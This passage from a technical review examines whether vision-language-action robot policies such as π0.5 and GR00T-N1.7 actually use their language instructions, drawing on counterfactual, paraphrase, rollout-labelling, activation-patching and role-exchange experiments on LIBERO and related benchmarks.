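| Spatial relation | put the block on the table | put the block under the table |

The simulator still checks the original goal. The *linguistic grounding score* is the success rate with the original instruction minus the success rate with the contradictory one. It resembles the language share but without the division, so a policy that normally succeeds half the time can score at most 50 points, however sensitive it is to language. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues report that all three policies often complete the original task despite the contradiction, which they call *linguistic blindness*.

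That name overstates what the test shows. If someone asks for the white bowl and the only bowls on the table are black, a helpful person might well bring a black one. The benchmark counts the same choice by a robot as a failure of grounding.

On the Goal suite, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT never complete the original task when given another task's instruction. If they put the wine bottle on the cabinet when instructed to put it "under the cabinet", they must have missed one word but used the rest of the instruction, because nothing else specifies that they should move the bottle. On the Object suite, the same kind of success could come from ignoring the whole instruction, so identical scores on two suites can have different explanations.

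Failures are also hard to interpret. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues propose adjusting the network's attention to give instruction words more weight, and they report fewer completions under contradictory instructions with no loss of normal performance. The robot may have responded to the contradiction, or the unusual wording may have disrupted its movements more than it did before the adjustment. Sorting the failed rollouts by whether the robot held still, moved without contact or touched something, as Jang and colleagues did, would help distinguish these explanations.

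Contradictions are most useful for finding out which words in a sentence affect the movement.

### Rewording as a control

A counterfactual instruction sets a new goal, but it also uses a sentence that was not paired with that scene in training and may not have appeared in training at all. If the robot fails, the unfamiliar wording may be the cause. A paraphrase tests the effect of wording separately by changing the words and keeping the goal.

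A policy that ignores language passes every paraphrase test, so passing one doesn't show that the policy understands its instructions. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* reports that paraphrasing the instruction lowers OpenVLA-OFT's success on the Object suite by 1.6 points, and that substituting another task's instruction lowers it by the same amount. Both changes are small enough to be noise, and the policy would probably have done as well with almost any sentence.

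Let $c$ be success with the correct instruction and $w$ success with another task's instruction. If a paraphrase misleads the policy no more than the wrong instruction does, it lowers success by at most $c - w$. A paraphrase score therefore means little unless $c - w$ is large. The table shows the change in success, in percentage points, when a paraphrase replaces the training instruction.

| Suite | OpenVLA-OFT | Base OpenVLA | π0.5 |
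|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | −1.0 | −38.0 | −1.2 |
| Object | −1.6 | −15.6 | +1.0 |
| Goal | −10.4 | −36.8 | −7.2 |
| Long | −3.0 | −19.0 | −4.0 |

Paraphrasing the instruction clearly hurts OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 only on Goal, where they need the instruction. Even there, these two stronger policies handle most rewordings. Paraphrasing removes 10% and 7% of their language-dependent success, respectively, compared with 48% for base OpenVLA.

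This also explains why other benchmarks seem to disagree. LIBERO-Plus found that changing the instruction reduced success less than most other changes did, and that policies often succeeded with a blank instruction. It concluded that fine-tuned VLAs rely largely on vision alone. LIBERO-Para, a 2026 benchmark of paraphrases, found that rewording the instruction lowered success by 22 to 52 points across seven VLAs. LIBERO-Para uses only the Goal suite, where success requires the instruction, whereas an average over all of LIBERO includes many scenes where the task is clear without it.

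The kind of rewording matters too. On Goal, OpenVLA-OFT's success drops about 33 points with LIBERO-Para's paraphrases, three times the loss in the table above. LIBERO-Para often changes the words for the objects and attributes most of the drop to that, while the paraphrases used for the table keep every reference to an object. A policy may therefore handle a new sentence structure but fail when the bowl is given a new name, so a paraphrase control for a counterfactual test should vary the same parts of the instruction as the counterfactual does.

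Within these limits, the control strengthens one earlier result. In the corrected LIBERO-PRO runs on Goal, π0.5 succeeded in 94.6% of rollouts with reworded instructions and 21.2% on changed tasks. Since π0.5 cannot do the Goal tasks without the instruction, its success with reworded instructions makes unfamiliar wording in general an unlikely explanation for such a large drop. Its 98.0% success with reworded instructions on Spatial is much weaker evidence that it can handle new wording, because it succeeds in 72.4% of rollouts there even when given another task's instruction.

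Even a careful paraphrase may change the task slightly. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, a language model wrote the paraphrases and a second one checked them. One author then reviewed 240 of them and judged that 78, about a third, no longer described the same task. Excluding these changed none of the losses by more than their margins of error. On Goal, the altered paraphrases lowered success more than the faithful ones (17.3 points against 8.6 for OpenVLA-OFT), which is some evidence that the policies respond to meaning as well as wording.

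For base OpenVLA on Spatial, wording seems to matter a great deal. Replacing single words lowered its success by 14.8 points, adding typing errors and odd capitals by 28.8, and restructuring sentences by 48.0. Across all paraphrases, success fell less when the new sentence resembled the training sentence, but human judgments of whether the two meant the same thing did not predict the drop. A policy that depends almost entirely on the sentence and its exact form behaves much like a table that matches memorised sentences to movements.

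Training on varied wording removed most of this sensitivity. Paraphrasing an instruction had lowered base OpenVLA's success by 38.0 points, but raised it by 2.0 points after 2,000 further training steps on the same Spatial demonstrations with paraphrased instructions. The model did equally well on phrasings held back from training. A control version with the same extra training on the original sentences still lost 32.0 points when instructions were paraphrased, so most of the improvement came from the varied wording.

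A policy could also achieve this by ignoring the instruction, which the wrong-instruction probe can detect. The retrained policy's language share stayed at 97%, so it still depended on the instruction. But it may have become too tolerant of rewording. On paraphrases that the human reviewer thought had changed the task, it lost only 1.9 points, compared with 40.2 for the control. Either the reviewer was too strict about Spatial's descriptions of where the bowl is, or the policy now overlooks differences that should change what it does.

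## What the robot does instead: labelled rollouts with swapped and shifted objects

Chen, Hou and colleagues had a person watch 381 rollouts of π0.5 on altered LIBERO tasks and label what the arm did. In most of the failures, the policy competently did something it had practised. The researchers call this pattern *instruction-action binding*, meaning that the policy uses the instruction to select a familiar family of movements and vision to adjust the details, even if the movement no longer fits the request.

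### Two indicators

The distinction between nuisance and counterfactual changes concerns only the task, since it depends on whether the correct action changes. Chen, Hou and colleagues add an indicator for the policy. They imagine an idealised policy that uses instructions as keys to a lookup table. Given an instruction $\ell$, it finds the most similar training instruction, numbered $k(\ell)$, and performs the movements that went with it. Suppose a test changes the instruction from $\ell$ to $\ell'$, the scene, or both. The policy indicator, $\Delta_k$, is 1 if $k(\ell)$ and $k(\ell')$ differ, meaning the lookup policy switches to another familiar behaviour, and 0 otherwise. The task indicator, $\Delta_a$, is 1 if the new combination of scene and instruction requires a different action, and 0 otherwise. Together the two indicators give four cells.

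| | Required action stays the same ($\Delta_a = 0$) | Required action changes ($\Delta_a = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Same familiar behaviour ($\Delta_k = 0$) | An ordinary paraphrase or a new colour. The old behaviour succeeds. | A swap, or a new instruction that the policy treats like the old one. The old behaviour fails. |
| Different familiar behaviour ($\Delta_k = 1$) | A paraphrase that resembles another task's instruction. The policy switches tasks when it shouldn't. | A new instruction that resembles another task's. The policy does that task, which may not be the requested one. |

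Chen, Hou and colleagues assign no test condition to the bottom left cell, but an unlucky paraphrase would belong there. Some of π0.5's failures with paraphrased Goal instructions may be such cases.

A policy in the bottom right cell can also succeed for an uninformative reason. Jang and colleagues found that GR00T-N1.7 switched to another Goal task on request, but it had practised the requested movement, so it may have done no more than a lookup table would. A result in this cell is informative only when the request matches none of the practised tasks.

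Nobody can observe $k$ in a real policy, because it belongs to the imagined table, but a test can still refute the model. In a swap the instruction stays the same, so a lookup policy has to repeat the old behaviour. A policy that finds the named object in its new place is doing more than looking up the instruction.

### The labels and the counts

The annotator compared each rollout with the original task, the changed task and the other training tasks, then gave it one of seven labels. The table below merges these labels into four groups. Chen, Hou and colleagues call a rollout *retrieval-like* if it followed the original task, followed another trained task or mixed parts of several. They use the term only to describe what the behaviour resembles and make no claim about how the network produces it.

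| Suite and change | Rollouts | Original task | Another trained task, or a mixture | Changed task | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: new verb | 33 | 27 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Goal: new object | 33 | 12 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Goal: new destination | 21 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Goal: several of these at once | 30 | 7 | 21 | 0 | 2 |
| Goal: only the first step of the instruction | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long: one of two objects replaced | 30 | 24 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
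| Long: new destination | 30 | 29 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Long: another task's instruction | 12 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Object: positions swapped | 30 | 25 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Object: target moved 10 cm | 30 | 0 | 4 | 25 | 1 |
| Object: both | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spatial: new object | 30 | 24 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Spatial: new description of the bowl's place | 60 | 1 | 7 | 47 | 5 |
| Spatial: new destination | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
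| All | 381 | 200 | 64 | 101 | 16 |

Overall, 69% of rollouts were retrieval-like, 27% followed or nearly followed the changed task, and 4% collapsed without a coherent movement. If the changes had simply confused the policy, far more rollouts would presumably have collapsed.

These percentages depend on which changes the experimenters chose and how often they used each. Two of the changes account for 72 of the 101 correct rollouts, and in both, familiar behaviour can still be right. A target that moves 10 cm stays close to its usual place, and a bowl with a newly described position still has to end up on the same plate. Of the 291 rollouts with other changes, 252 (87%) were retrieval-like and 29 (10%) followed the changed task. The 87% is the better estimate of how often π0.5 falls back on familiar behaviour when doing so is a mistake.

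LangGap left open whether π0.5 tries to carry an object to a new destination and drops it on the way. When π0.5 was given a new destination on Spatial, the annotator saw it follow the original placement in all 30 rollouts, and the simulator registered the original task as complete in 29 of them. The robot apparently didn't attempt the new destination, so these rollouts don't test whether it could have carried the bowl there.

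A second annotator independently labelled 117 rollouts, the first from each test set-up. On whether a rollout was retrieval-like or correct, the two agreed in 90.6% of cases. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.78, which implies a chance agreement of about 58%. This is good enough to support the main result. For the finer question of which kind of familiar behaviour a rollout showed, kappa was 0.73 overall and about 0.65 on Goal, where switches between tasks matter most.

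Chen, Hou and colleagues also compared the recorded paths with the demonstrations automatically. In 87 of the 99 Goal rollouts that the annotator had labelled as the original or another trained task, the nearest demonstration came from the labelled task. This supports the annotator's judgement of which task the arm performed. It is weaker evidence that the rollouts resembled a trained task at all, because every rollout has a nearest demonstration.

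The 381 rollouts come from 117 set-ups, about three for each. The robot probably behaves similarly across rollouts of the same set-up, so they carry less information than 381 independent tests would. The published 95% interval for the retrieval-like share, 64.5% to 73.7%, treats every rollout as independent and is therefore probably too narrow.

GR00T-N1.7 gave similar totals on the same 381 tests, with 73% retrieval-like, 14% correct and 13% collapsed. Most of its collapses were on Goal, where more than a quarter of its rollouts had no coherent movement. On Long it never followed the changed task.

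### Swapped, shifted, and both at once

The Object tests kept the instruction the same and changed only the scene. They address a problem with LIBERO-PRO's swap scores, which fall both when the robot goes for the wrong object and when it goes for the right one but fails to reach it.

Suppose the robot is told to pick up the tomato sauce, which usually stands in a particular place. The experimenters swap the sauce with another item, move the sauce 10 cm, or swap the two and then move the other item 10 cm from the sauce's usual place. Three simple rules predict different results.

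| Rule | Swapped | Moved 10 cm | Swapped and moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the stored path | reaches the other item | closes the gripper beside the sauce | closes the gripper beside the other item |
| Go to the usual area and take what stands there | takes the other item | takes the sauce | takes the other item |
| Take what the instruction names | takes the sauce | takes the sauce | takes the sauce |
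| What π0.5 did | kept its original choice in 25 of 30 | took the sauce, or nearly, in 25 of 30 | tracked the other item in 9 of 9 |

After the swap, π0.5 was correct in 3 of 30 rollouts, and in 25 it did what it would have done before the swap. Its low swap score on Object therefore comes mostly from going for the wrong thing rather than from failing to reach a distant target.

The 10 cm shift gives the opposite result, with 25 correct or nearly correct rollouts. This fits the gradual decline with distance that Singh and Kanjilal measured. But the shift alone can't show what the arm was tracking, because the only object near the usual place was also the one the instruction named.

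The combined test distinguishes between these possibilities. In all nine rollouts, the arm reached for the item that was now near the usual place, and it went to that item's shifted position. A robot that repeated stored coordinates would have closed its gripper where the sauce used to be. So vision guided the reach, but the usual place determined which object the robot reached for. Nine rollouts is a small sample, especially if they come from only a few scenes. Even if all nine were independent, the true rate of this behavior could plausibly be as low as 70%.

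The same conclusion may not hold for GR00T-N1.7, which followed the changed requirement in only 11 of the 69 Object rollouts. Chen, Hou and colleagues don't break its labels down by type of change, but it coped with at most 11 of the 30 rollouts with 10 cm shifts, compared with 25 for π0.5. GR00T-N1.7 may therefore be much closer to repeating a stored path, which would also fit its near-zero success in swap tests. The two policies may use different mechanisms even though their overall proportions of retrieval-like rollouts are similar.

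The combined test also doesn't show whether π0.5 can tell the two items apart. The robot could recognise the sauce but still take the other item because its habit of reaching for the usual place overrides the instruction. It could also take that item because it detects only a graspable grocery item near the usual place and can't identify it, in which case it lacks the perception needed to follow the instruction. A competence check like that of Geirhos and colleagues would place both items at equal distances from the usual place and request each in turn. The swap test would then use only pairs that the robot had told apart.

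A test that swapped fruit has the same gap. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a policy was instructed to put a named fruit on a plate. When the experimenters swapped the target with another object, the policy grasped the target in its new place in 3 of 18 episodes and reached for the old place in the other 15. When they changed only the fruit named in the instruction, such as from "pear" to "peach", it reached for the original fruit in all 10 episodes. The paper attributes this to memorising the layout, which is likely, since the arm usually went to the same place after either change. But the experimenters did not try a small shift, which could have separated a stored path from visual tracking, or establish that the policy could distinguish a pear from a peach.

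### Doing another trained task

On Goal, the typical failure depended on how much of the instruction had changed. When only the verb changed, π0.5 kept to the original task in 27 of 33 rollouts. When several parts changed, it kept to the original task in 7 of 30 and did a different trained task in 21. Chen, Hou and colleagues argue that a policy that ignored language would mostly have stayed on the original path, so the new instruction must have led π0.5 to the other task.

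The conclusion is probably right, but the argument for it is flawed. All ten Goal tasks share one scene, so nothing in the scene would keep a policy that ignores the instruction on the original path. Such a policy would carry out its default task, such as putting the bowl on the plate, and the annotator would label this as another trained task unless it happened to be the original one. The 21 of 30 result alone is therefore compatible with a policy that ignores the instruction.

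Blindness is a much weaker explanation for the differences between types of change. A blind policy would do the original task equally often whatever the wording, apart from differences in which tasks the tests used, but π0.5 did it in 82% of rollouts with a new verb and 23% with combined changes. The wording clearly affected what π0.5 did, although none of the 30 rollouts with combined changes followed the new instruction. Some of the 21 switches may still have been default behaviour, triggered by a sentence that no longer resembled any particular task.

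Switching between trained tasks also occurred within a single rollout. In one Long example, the instruction asked for a new combination of two objects. π0.5 completed a segment of one trained task and then began a segment of another, without performing the requested combination. Such mixtures occurred in only 5 of 381 rollouts.

In scenes with objects, the instruction has much less influence over which target the robot approaches. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, changed the target named in the instruction to another visible, reachable object from training. π0.5 made a committed approach to the original target in 86.5% of trials and to the newly named one in 13.0%. GR00T-N1.7 and two policies that also learn to predict future images, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, approached the original target in more than 96% of trials. On a real arm, π0.5 approached the original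 target in 80.8% of trials and GR00T-N1.7 in 94.2%.

These figures are hard to reconcile with those of Zhang, Li and colleagues. In their tests on Object, π0.5 usually changed course and headed for where the requested object had stood in the training scene for that object. The two groups used different sets of scenes, and their copies of π0.5 may have differed. Differences in scoring may also explain some of the disagreement. If the milk stood in its training scene roughly where the soup stands in this one, a reach to that spot would be scored as a memorised movement for milk in one study and as an approach to the soup in the other.

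### Finding the executed task inside the network

If the instruction selects a familiar task, the policy's internal state should reflect that selection before the arm moves. In π0.5, the *action expert* generates the movements. It receives the instruction only through stored vectors, called keys and values, that the vision-language backbone computes from the images and the sentence.

Chen, Hou and colleagues took 45 Goal rollouts in which π0.5 had done the wrong trained task. For each one, they kept the camera images fixed and computed the stored vectors for the altered instruction and for each of the ten trained instructions. They ranked the ten trained tasks by how closely their vectors matched those of the altered instruction. The task that the robot actually performed came first in 34 cases and among the top three in 43. A random ranking would put it first in four or five cases.

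A simpler explanation is that the altered instruction shared words with the instruction for the executed task. To test this, they ranked the trained instructions by word overlap with the altered one, giving rare words more weight. The executed task's instruction ranked first in 22 cases, so word overlap explains much of the result but not all.

The gap between 34 and 22 may still reflect the sentence more than any decision about the task. Language models can represent "set the dish on the cooker" and "put the bowl on the stove" as similar even though they share few important words. A comparison with a language model given only the text would show how much of the ranking depends on similarity in meaning. Either way, the result fits the lookup model well, in which the policy does the task whose instruction is closest in its own representation.

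A readout can also detect information that the policy doesn't use. Jiang and colleagues trained linear classifiers, or *probes*, to identify the requested object from π0.5's and GR00T-N1.7's internal representations of the instruction. The probes were almost always right, although both policies usually went for another object. The networks therefore still encoded the requested object's name at that stage. This doesn't show that they had located the object in the image or were using it as a goal, because the probes read representations of an instruction that names the object.

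Their other measurements suggest where the information may lose its influence. Before fine-tuning, π0.5's representations of instructions clustered by the object they named. Afterwards, those in the middle layers clustered mainly by scene. In one example, the instruction changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but attention from the target's name stayed on the tomato sauce, which the arm then grasped. *DeRail* (2026) reports that differences between tasks persist throughout π0.5's language backbone but become much weaker in the action expert. These findings are correlational, and Jiang and colleagues claim no causal mechanism for the failure.

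### Replacing the internal state

Changing the internal state and watching the arm gives more direct evidence. Chen, Hou and colleagues ran π0.5 on one Object task, but each time the policy chose new movements, they replaced the backbone's stored vectors with vectors from another task's instruction and first camera images. They ran four rollouts for each of the 50 ordered pairs of tasks in which the other task's target was present in the scene.

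With the replacement, the arm ended nearer to the other task's target than to the original one in 109 of 200 rollouts, compared with none when the original task's vectors were used. It no longer completed the original task in any of the 200 rollouts, down from all 200. When the experimenters replaced the features that GR00T-N1.7's action component reads, the arm similarly ended nearer to the other target in 121 of 200 rollouts.

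Neither policy ever completed the other task. This is unsurprising, because the inserted state was captured at the start of a rollout in a different scene and never updated. Without current images, the action expert couldn't adjust the reach or detect whether the gripper held anything. The experiment shows that the stored state can redirect the arm, but not that inserting a task's state is enough to make the policy complete that task.

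The 109 successes were also spread very unevenly across the 50 pairs. For 25 pairs the arm ended nearer to the other target in all four rollouts, and for 21 it never did. The layout may explain this. If the inserted state sends the arm to where the other target stood in its own scene, the arm will end up near that target only when the target is in a similar place in the current scene. Of the 19 pairs where the inserted state failed to redirect GR00T-N1.7, 14 also failed with the other policy, which suggests that the failures depend more on the scenes than on either network.

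Because the inserted state combined another task's instruction with another task's images, the experiment doesn't show which of them moved the arm. Two smaller tests separate them. In the first, the experimenters kept the Goal scene fixed and, for a single decision, inserted the state for a different instruction. The planned movement shifted more towards the movement demonstrated for that instruction (cosine similarity 0.44) than towards those for other tasks (0.18), where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation. In the second, they used recorded frames from a real arm and replaced only the part of the state that came from the instruction or only the part that came from vision. Replacing the instruction part redirected the planned movement in about three quarters of 48 pairs, and replacing the vision part did so in about a fifth. The instruction therefore causally affects the arm's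 planned movement, at least over short stretches.

An intervention deeper in the network appears to show the opposite about π0.5. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, recorded activity in late layers of the action expert during one task and inserted it while the policy was doing another. By their measure, which compares the arm's actions with those of both tasks, π0.5 followed the inserted task 99.6% of the time. On a real arm, they moved the inserted task's object by 10 to 15 cm. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the recorded position and closed on the wrong block or on empty air. They conclude that these policies fail when objects are moved because they run movement programs tied to fixed coordinates.

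Without the insertion, π0.5 went to the moved object, as it did in the 10 cm shifts of Chen, Hou and colleagues, so that conclusion goes too far for this policy. By the late layers of the action expert, the network has already computed most of the movement from the camera images, so inserting recorded activity there is rather like playing back a recording. The result shows what those layers contain, but not that the policy ignores its cameras when it runs without the insertion.

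Grant and colleagues also edited the vision-language backbone at the positions of the instruction. When the robot received no instruction, this edit restored the choice of goal in four of the five architectures they tested. The exception was OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate action expert. Random edits and edits for the wrong task did not restore the choice of goal. Like the other interventions, this result places the choice of task largely in the backbone and the details of the movement in the action expert.

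### Which words affect the movement

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (October 2026), Wulff and Cangelosi tested the effect of individual words by altering the instructions for 10,000 recorded moments from the Long suite. They used synonyms, more general words ("drinking vessel" for "mug"), reversed directions ("left" for "right"), names of objects that appear in no LIBERO scene, and an empty instruction.

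They used *activation patching* to find where an altered word has its effect. They ran the policy with the original instruction and with the altered one, then repeated the altered run with one layer's activity copied from the original run. They measured how much this changed the error relative to the demonstrated action. They also used *attribution patching*, which estimates the same effect from gradients and needs far less computation.

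GR00T-N1.7 reacted most strongly to reversed directions, mainly in its early layers. Naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym for an object that was present. π0.5 also reacted less to absent objects than to changes of verb. If these policies searched for the named object before selecting a movement, naming an absent object should have had a much larger effect than using a synonym.

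The evidence is weaker for π0.5 than for GR00T-N1.7. Across layers and types of change, the low-compute estimate correlated almost perfectly with exact patching for GR00T-N1.7 (0.95) but hardly at all for π0.5 (0.09). For reversed directions in π0.5, the estimated effect was the largest positive one of any change, but exact patching gave a negative effect. The estimates for individual layers of π0.5 therefore deserve little weight.

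Using the Long suite probably matters too, because its scenes often make the next movement clear without the nouns in the instruction. Many of the sampled moments also came from the middle of a task, when the object already in the gripper may determine what happens next. Wulff and Cangelosi acknowledge that LIBERO's short, formulaic instructions and constrained scenes probably make the policies look less sensitive to language than they would be elsewhere.

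They also measured every error against the original demonstration and never ran rollouts with the altered instructions. If "left plate" becomes "right plate" and the policy correctly turns towards the right plate, its error rises, just as it would if the new word had sent the arm off course. The strong reaction to directions therefore shows that these words affect the movement, but not that the policies use them correctly. Full rollouts that recorded which plate the arm went to would show whether they do.

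## Familiar objects in unusual roles, and goals changed in mid-action

A policy can react to a word such as "on" without using it correctly. Evaluators can test for this by comparing how the policy responds to two instructions that contain the same words but require opposite results, such as "put the cube on the plate" and "put the plate on the cube".

### Exchanging two objects

In a *role exchange*, the robot receives two instructions in the same scene, with the same words in a different order. A robot that can carry out the first has presumably recognised both objects and connected them with their names. If it then fails the second, it probably didn't fail because the words or objects were unfamiliar.

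The exchange can also expose a policy that responds to which words an instruction contains but not to their order. Such a policy behaves the same way for both instructions, so its two success rates can't add up to more than 1. The same limit applies to a policy that ignores language in a LangGap scene.

Exchanging the objects' roles can change the physical task. A gripper can close around a cube from above, but it has to pinch a plate by the rim, and a plate balances badly on something smaller. Some exchanges are impossible, such as putting a rack in a bottle instead of a bottle in a rack. Two bowls of the same size would need the same grasp in both directions, but the instruction would then have to distinguish them by colour or position, which the robot could also get wrong.

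There are few measured results for strict exchanges. Developers more often recombine objects and destinations. *APT* (2026) swaps the objects between two trained tasks, and *Riemann-1.0* (2026) has the robot put familiar cubes onto plates and into bowls in new combinations. The objects keep their usual roles in these tests, since the robot still carries the cubes and puts things on the plates. *NoTVLA* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a strict exchange with a task that reverses a trained stacking order.

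### The plate on the cube

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025; not the Fang behind LIBERO-CF) report results for both directions of one exchange of object roles in *From Intention to Execution*. Their benchmark, INT-ACT, has 50 simulated tasks built around BridgeV2, a large collection of real-robot demonstrations. Four of the tasks combine familiar objects in relations they consider new: a carrot on a sponge, an eggplant on a sponge, a cube on a plate and a small plate on a green cube.

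The tested policies date from 2024 and early 2025, and each attempted every task from 24 starting arrangements with three random seeds. One version of π0 started from the released model, which was already trained on data from many robots, and was then fine-tuned on BridgeV2. Another started from the vision-language model alone, with BridgeV2 as its only robot data. SpatialVLA and Magma are two other VLAs. The table gives percentages of rollouts. "Approached" means that the gripper came near the object it was meant to pick up, and the last column shows how often the robot moved the cube when it should have moved the plate.

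| Policy | Cube on plate: approached, grasped, completed | Plate on cube: approached, grasped, completed | Moved the cube instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, released model | 100, 85, 75 | 89, 14, 0 | 6 |
| π0, BridgeV2 only | 100, 94, 88 | 100, 72, 14 | 7 |
| SpatialVLA | 100, 58, 46 | 79, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Magma | 100, 83, 33 | 86, 35, 10 | 3 |

When told to put the plate on the cube, none of the four policies moved the cube in more than 7% of rollouts, as a robot with a habit of putting the cube on the plate would have done. The BridgeV2-only π0 grasped the plate in 72% of rollouts, so it mostly picked the right object but then couldn't get it onto the cube. Completion rates alone make this failure look like the habit. Even for the best policy, the success rates for the two instructions add up to only about 1.01, which is no real evidence of sensitivity to word order.

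So the exchange mainly exposed a lack of skill. The released π0 grasped the cube six times as often as the plate, although it approached both in most rollouts. Two of the policies sometimes completed the task, so it is possible, but INT-ACT has no scripted controller to show how often a competent robot would succeed.

The exchange is also imperfect. Judging by the task names, the plate is called "small" and the cube "green" in only one direction, so a policy may have responded to something other than word order. Neither direction was the trained one, since Fang, Zhang and colleagues count the cube on the plate as a new relation too. At most, the policies had a general habit of putting things on plates. INT-ACT includes a task of stacking one cube on another, but no version with the two cubes swapped. Swapping them would have kept the grasp nearly the same.

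### What the intention score measures

"Approached" in the table is INT-ACT's *intention score*, the share of rollouts in which the gripper at some point comes within 5 cm of the correct object to pick up. It is looser than the grounding rate, which requires a touch. INT-ACT reports it separately from grasping and task completion, so a robot that reaches for the carrot and drops it still counts as having approached it.

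The scores below are averaged over the four new relations, again in per cent. Octo is an older kind of robot policy that does not use a vision-language model as its backbone.

| Policy | Original tasks: approached, grasped, completed | New relations: approached, grasped, completed |
|---|---|---|
| π0, released model | 99, 78, 48 | 93, 61, 40 |
| π0, BridgeV2 only | 100, 87, 68 | 99, 82, 61 |
| SpatialVLA | 100, 59, 40 | 94, 44, 21 |
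| Magma | 97, 58, 29 | 83, 50, 21 |
| Octo Base | 75, 28, 8 | 22, 6, 1 |

Fang, Zhang and colleagues call the difference between approaching and completing the *intention-action gap*. They conclude that the vision-language backbone gives a policy a sound idea of what to do, but the policy fails to carry it out. The gap is real, but "intention" overstates what the score measures, because it covers only the object to be picked up. A robot told to put the carrot on the sponge gets full credit for approaching the carrot, even if it then carries the carrot somewhere else.

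These scenes also contain little besides the two objects in the instruction. With a carrot and a sponge on the table, a policy that ignored language and put the graspable object on the flat one would do well. The BridgeV2-only π0 put the carrot on the sponge in 60% of rollouts, slightly more often than on the usual plate (54%). In LangGap, where the usual plate was still in the scene, π0.5 never succeeded with a new destination. INT-ACT's sponge tasks use an unusual relation but include no trained alternative.

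With unrelated distractors on the table, the released π0 still approached the right object in 97% to 100% of rollouts on five tasks. On the sixth, the instruction was to put the orange juice on the plate, and the experimenters placed an orange nearby. The intention score fell from 88% to 1%, and the robot moved something else in 78% of rollouts. The other VLAs made the same kind of mistake. The models probably failed to connect the phrase "orange juice" with the carton, which would explain the mistake without any habit of handling oranges.

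*Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) tested whether a robot would follow instructions that conflicted with a learned habit. It trained SmolVLA to pick up objects that each appeared in three of five regions of the table, then tested it with each object in the other two. The robot had practised with every object and in every region, but not with these pairings. It always reached the instructed object in the familiar pairings, but far less often in the new ones. Its rate of grasping any object fell much less, so it could still grasp, but the instruction no longer determined which object it grasped.

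INT-ACT tested policies that are now more than a year old, and nobody seems to have published results on its relation tasks for π0.5, GR00T-N1.7 or anything later. *Act with Intent* (2026) reports newer results on what appear to be the four original tasks. GR00T-N1.7 averages 64.3% on them, or 84.7% with the paper's own training method. The 64.3% is no better than the 68% scored by π0 trained only on BridgeV2, and neither GR00T-N1.7 result shows how the policy would respond when told to put a plate on a cube.

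### One goal described from either side

Before blaming habit for a failed role exchange, experimenters need to know whether the policy's language model correctly interprets which object goes where. Abbas, Seraj and colleagues (2026), in *Same Goal, Different Words*, tested this by reversing the objects' roles in the sentence while keeping the goal the same. One instruction is to move the mustard bottle so that the bottle is to the right of the raisin box, and the other is to move the bottle so that the box is to the left of the bottle.

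They ran 864 simulated rollouts with three *world-action models*, policies that predict future observations along with their actions. They tested each wording from the same starting states. Describing the goal from the side of the stationary object lowered the rate of stable placement by 12.2 percentage points on average (95% interval 8.6 to 15.4). When the goal was to place the mustard to the right of the box, success fell from 20 of 24 rollouts to 2.

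Part of the problem may arise before the robot moves. Given only the text of ten such instructions, the language model used by FLUX 3 Action, one of the policies, reversed the relation in six of the versions that start from the stationary object. Cosmos3 Nano's language model got all ten right from text alone, but made errors on two of them when it also received images. If a policy built on FLUX 3 Action's language model put the wrong object on top in a role exchange, it could have misread the instruction rather than followed a habit.

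The same experiments show why "on" is a better relation for these tests than "behind" or "left of". In one rollout, the robot was supposed to put a cube behind a bowl but pushed the bowl forward instead. The final arrangement was correct, so the rollout counted as a success. Three of the twelve goals were already true before the robot moved. To put one object on another, the robot normally has to lift the named object.

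Abbas and colleagues also included the symmetrical case, with two bowls and instructions to stack either one on the other. A scripted controller had confirmed that both directions were feasible from all eight starting states. Their analysis compares wordings rather than directions, but the set-up is close to a clean role-exchange test. Such a test would also need to train a policy on one direction first, so that it has a habit that conflicts with the instruction to stack the other way.

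### Changing the target when the gripper is there

In the tests described so far, the instruction was fixed from the start of the rollout. *GE-Act 2.0* (AgiBot Research Team, 2026) changed it halfway. GE-Act 2.0 is a world-action model that first predicts how the scene should look next, given the instruction, and then works out the movements that lead there. The team tested it on a real two-armed robot without fine-tuning it for the tasks.

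In one test, the robot was first told to grasp the green cup. When the gripper was at that cup, the instruction changed to the blue cup, and when it was at the blue cup, to the orange one. After each change, the arm briefly kept moving towards the old target before turning away, and it finally grasped the orange cup. In another test, the right arm was at the green cup when the instruction changed to grasping the orange cup with the left arm. The right arm stopped its task, and the left arm completed the new one.

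A third test concerned an unusual relation between objects. A cup stood beside a shoe and a shoebox, and the robot successfully put the cup into the shoebox, as instructed.

These demonstrations come from the developers, who show one rollout of each, label them as illustrative, and report no trial counts or success rates. A policy that succeeded in one attempt out of five would also produce a successful video after a few tries. So the demonstrations show that GE-Act 2.0 can abandon a target it has almost reached, but not how often it does.

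The failure appeared in preliminary experiments with earlier, weaker variants of the model. Once the gripper had approached an object, the policy often continued with that object even after the instruction had changed. The AgiBot team suggest that the cause is a *state-action prior*, because in the training data a gripper that has reached object A nearly always goes on to grasp A. They give no rates for these variants either, so the size of the improvement is unknown. It is also unknown which change to the model produced it.

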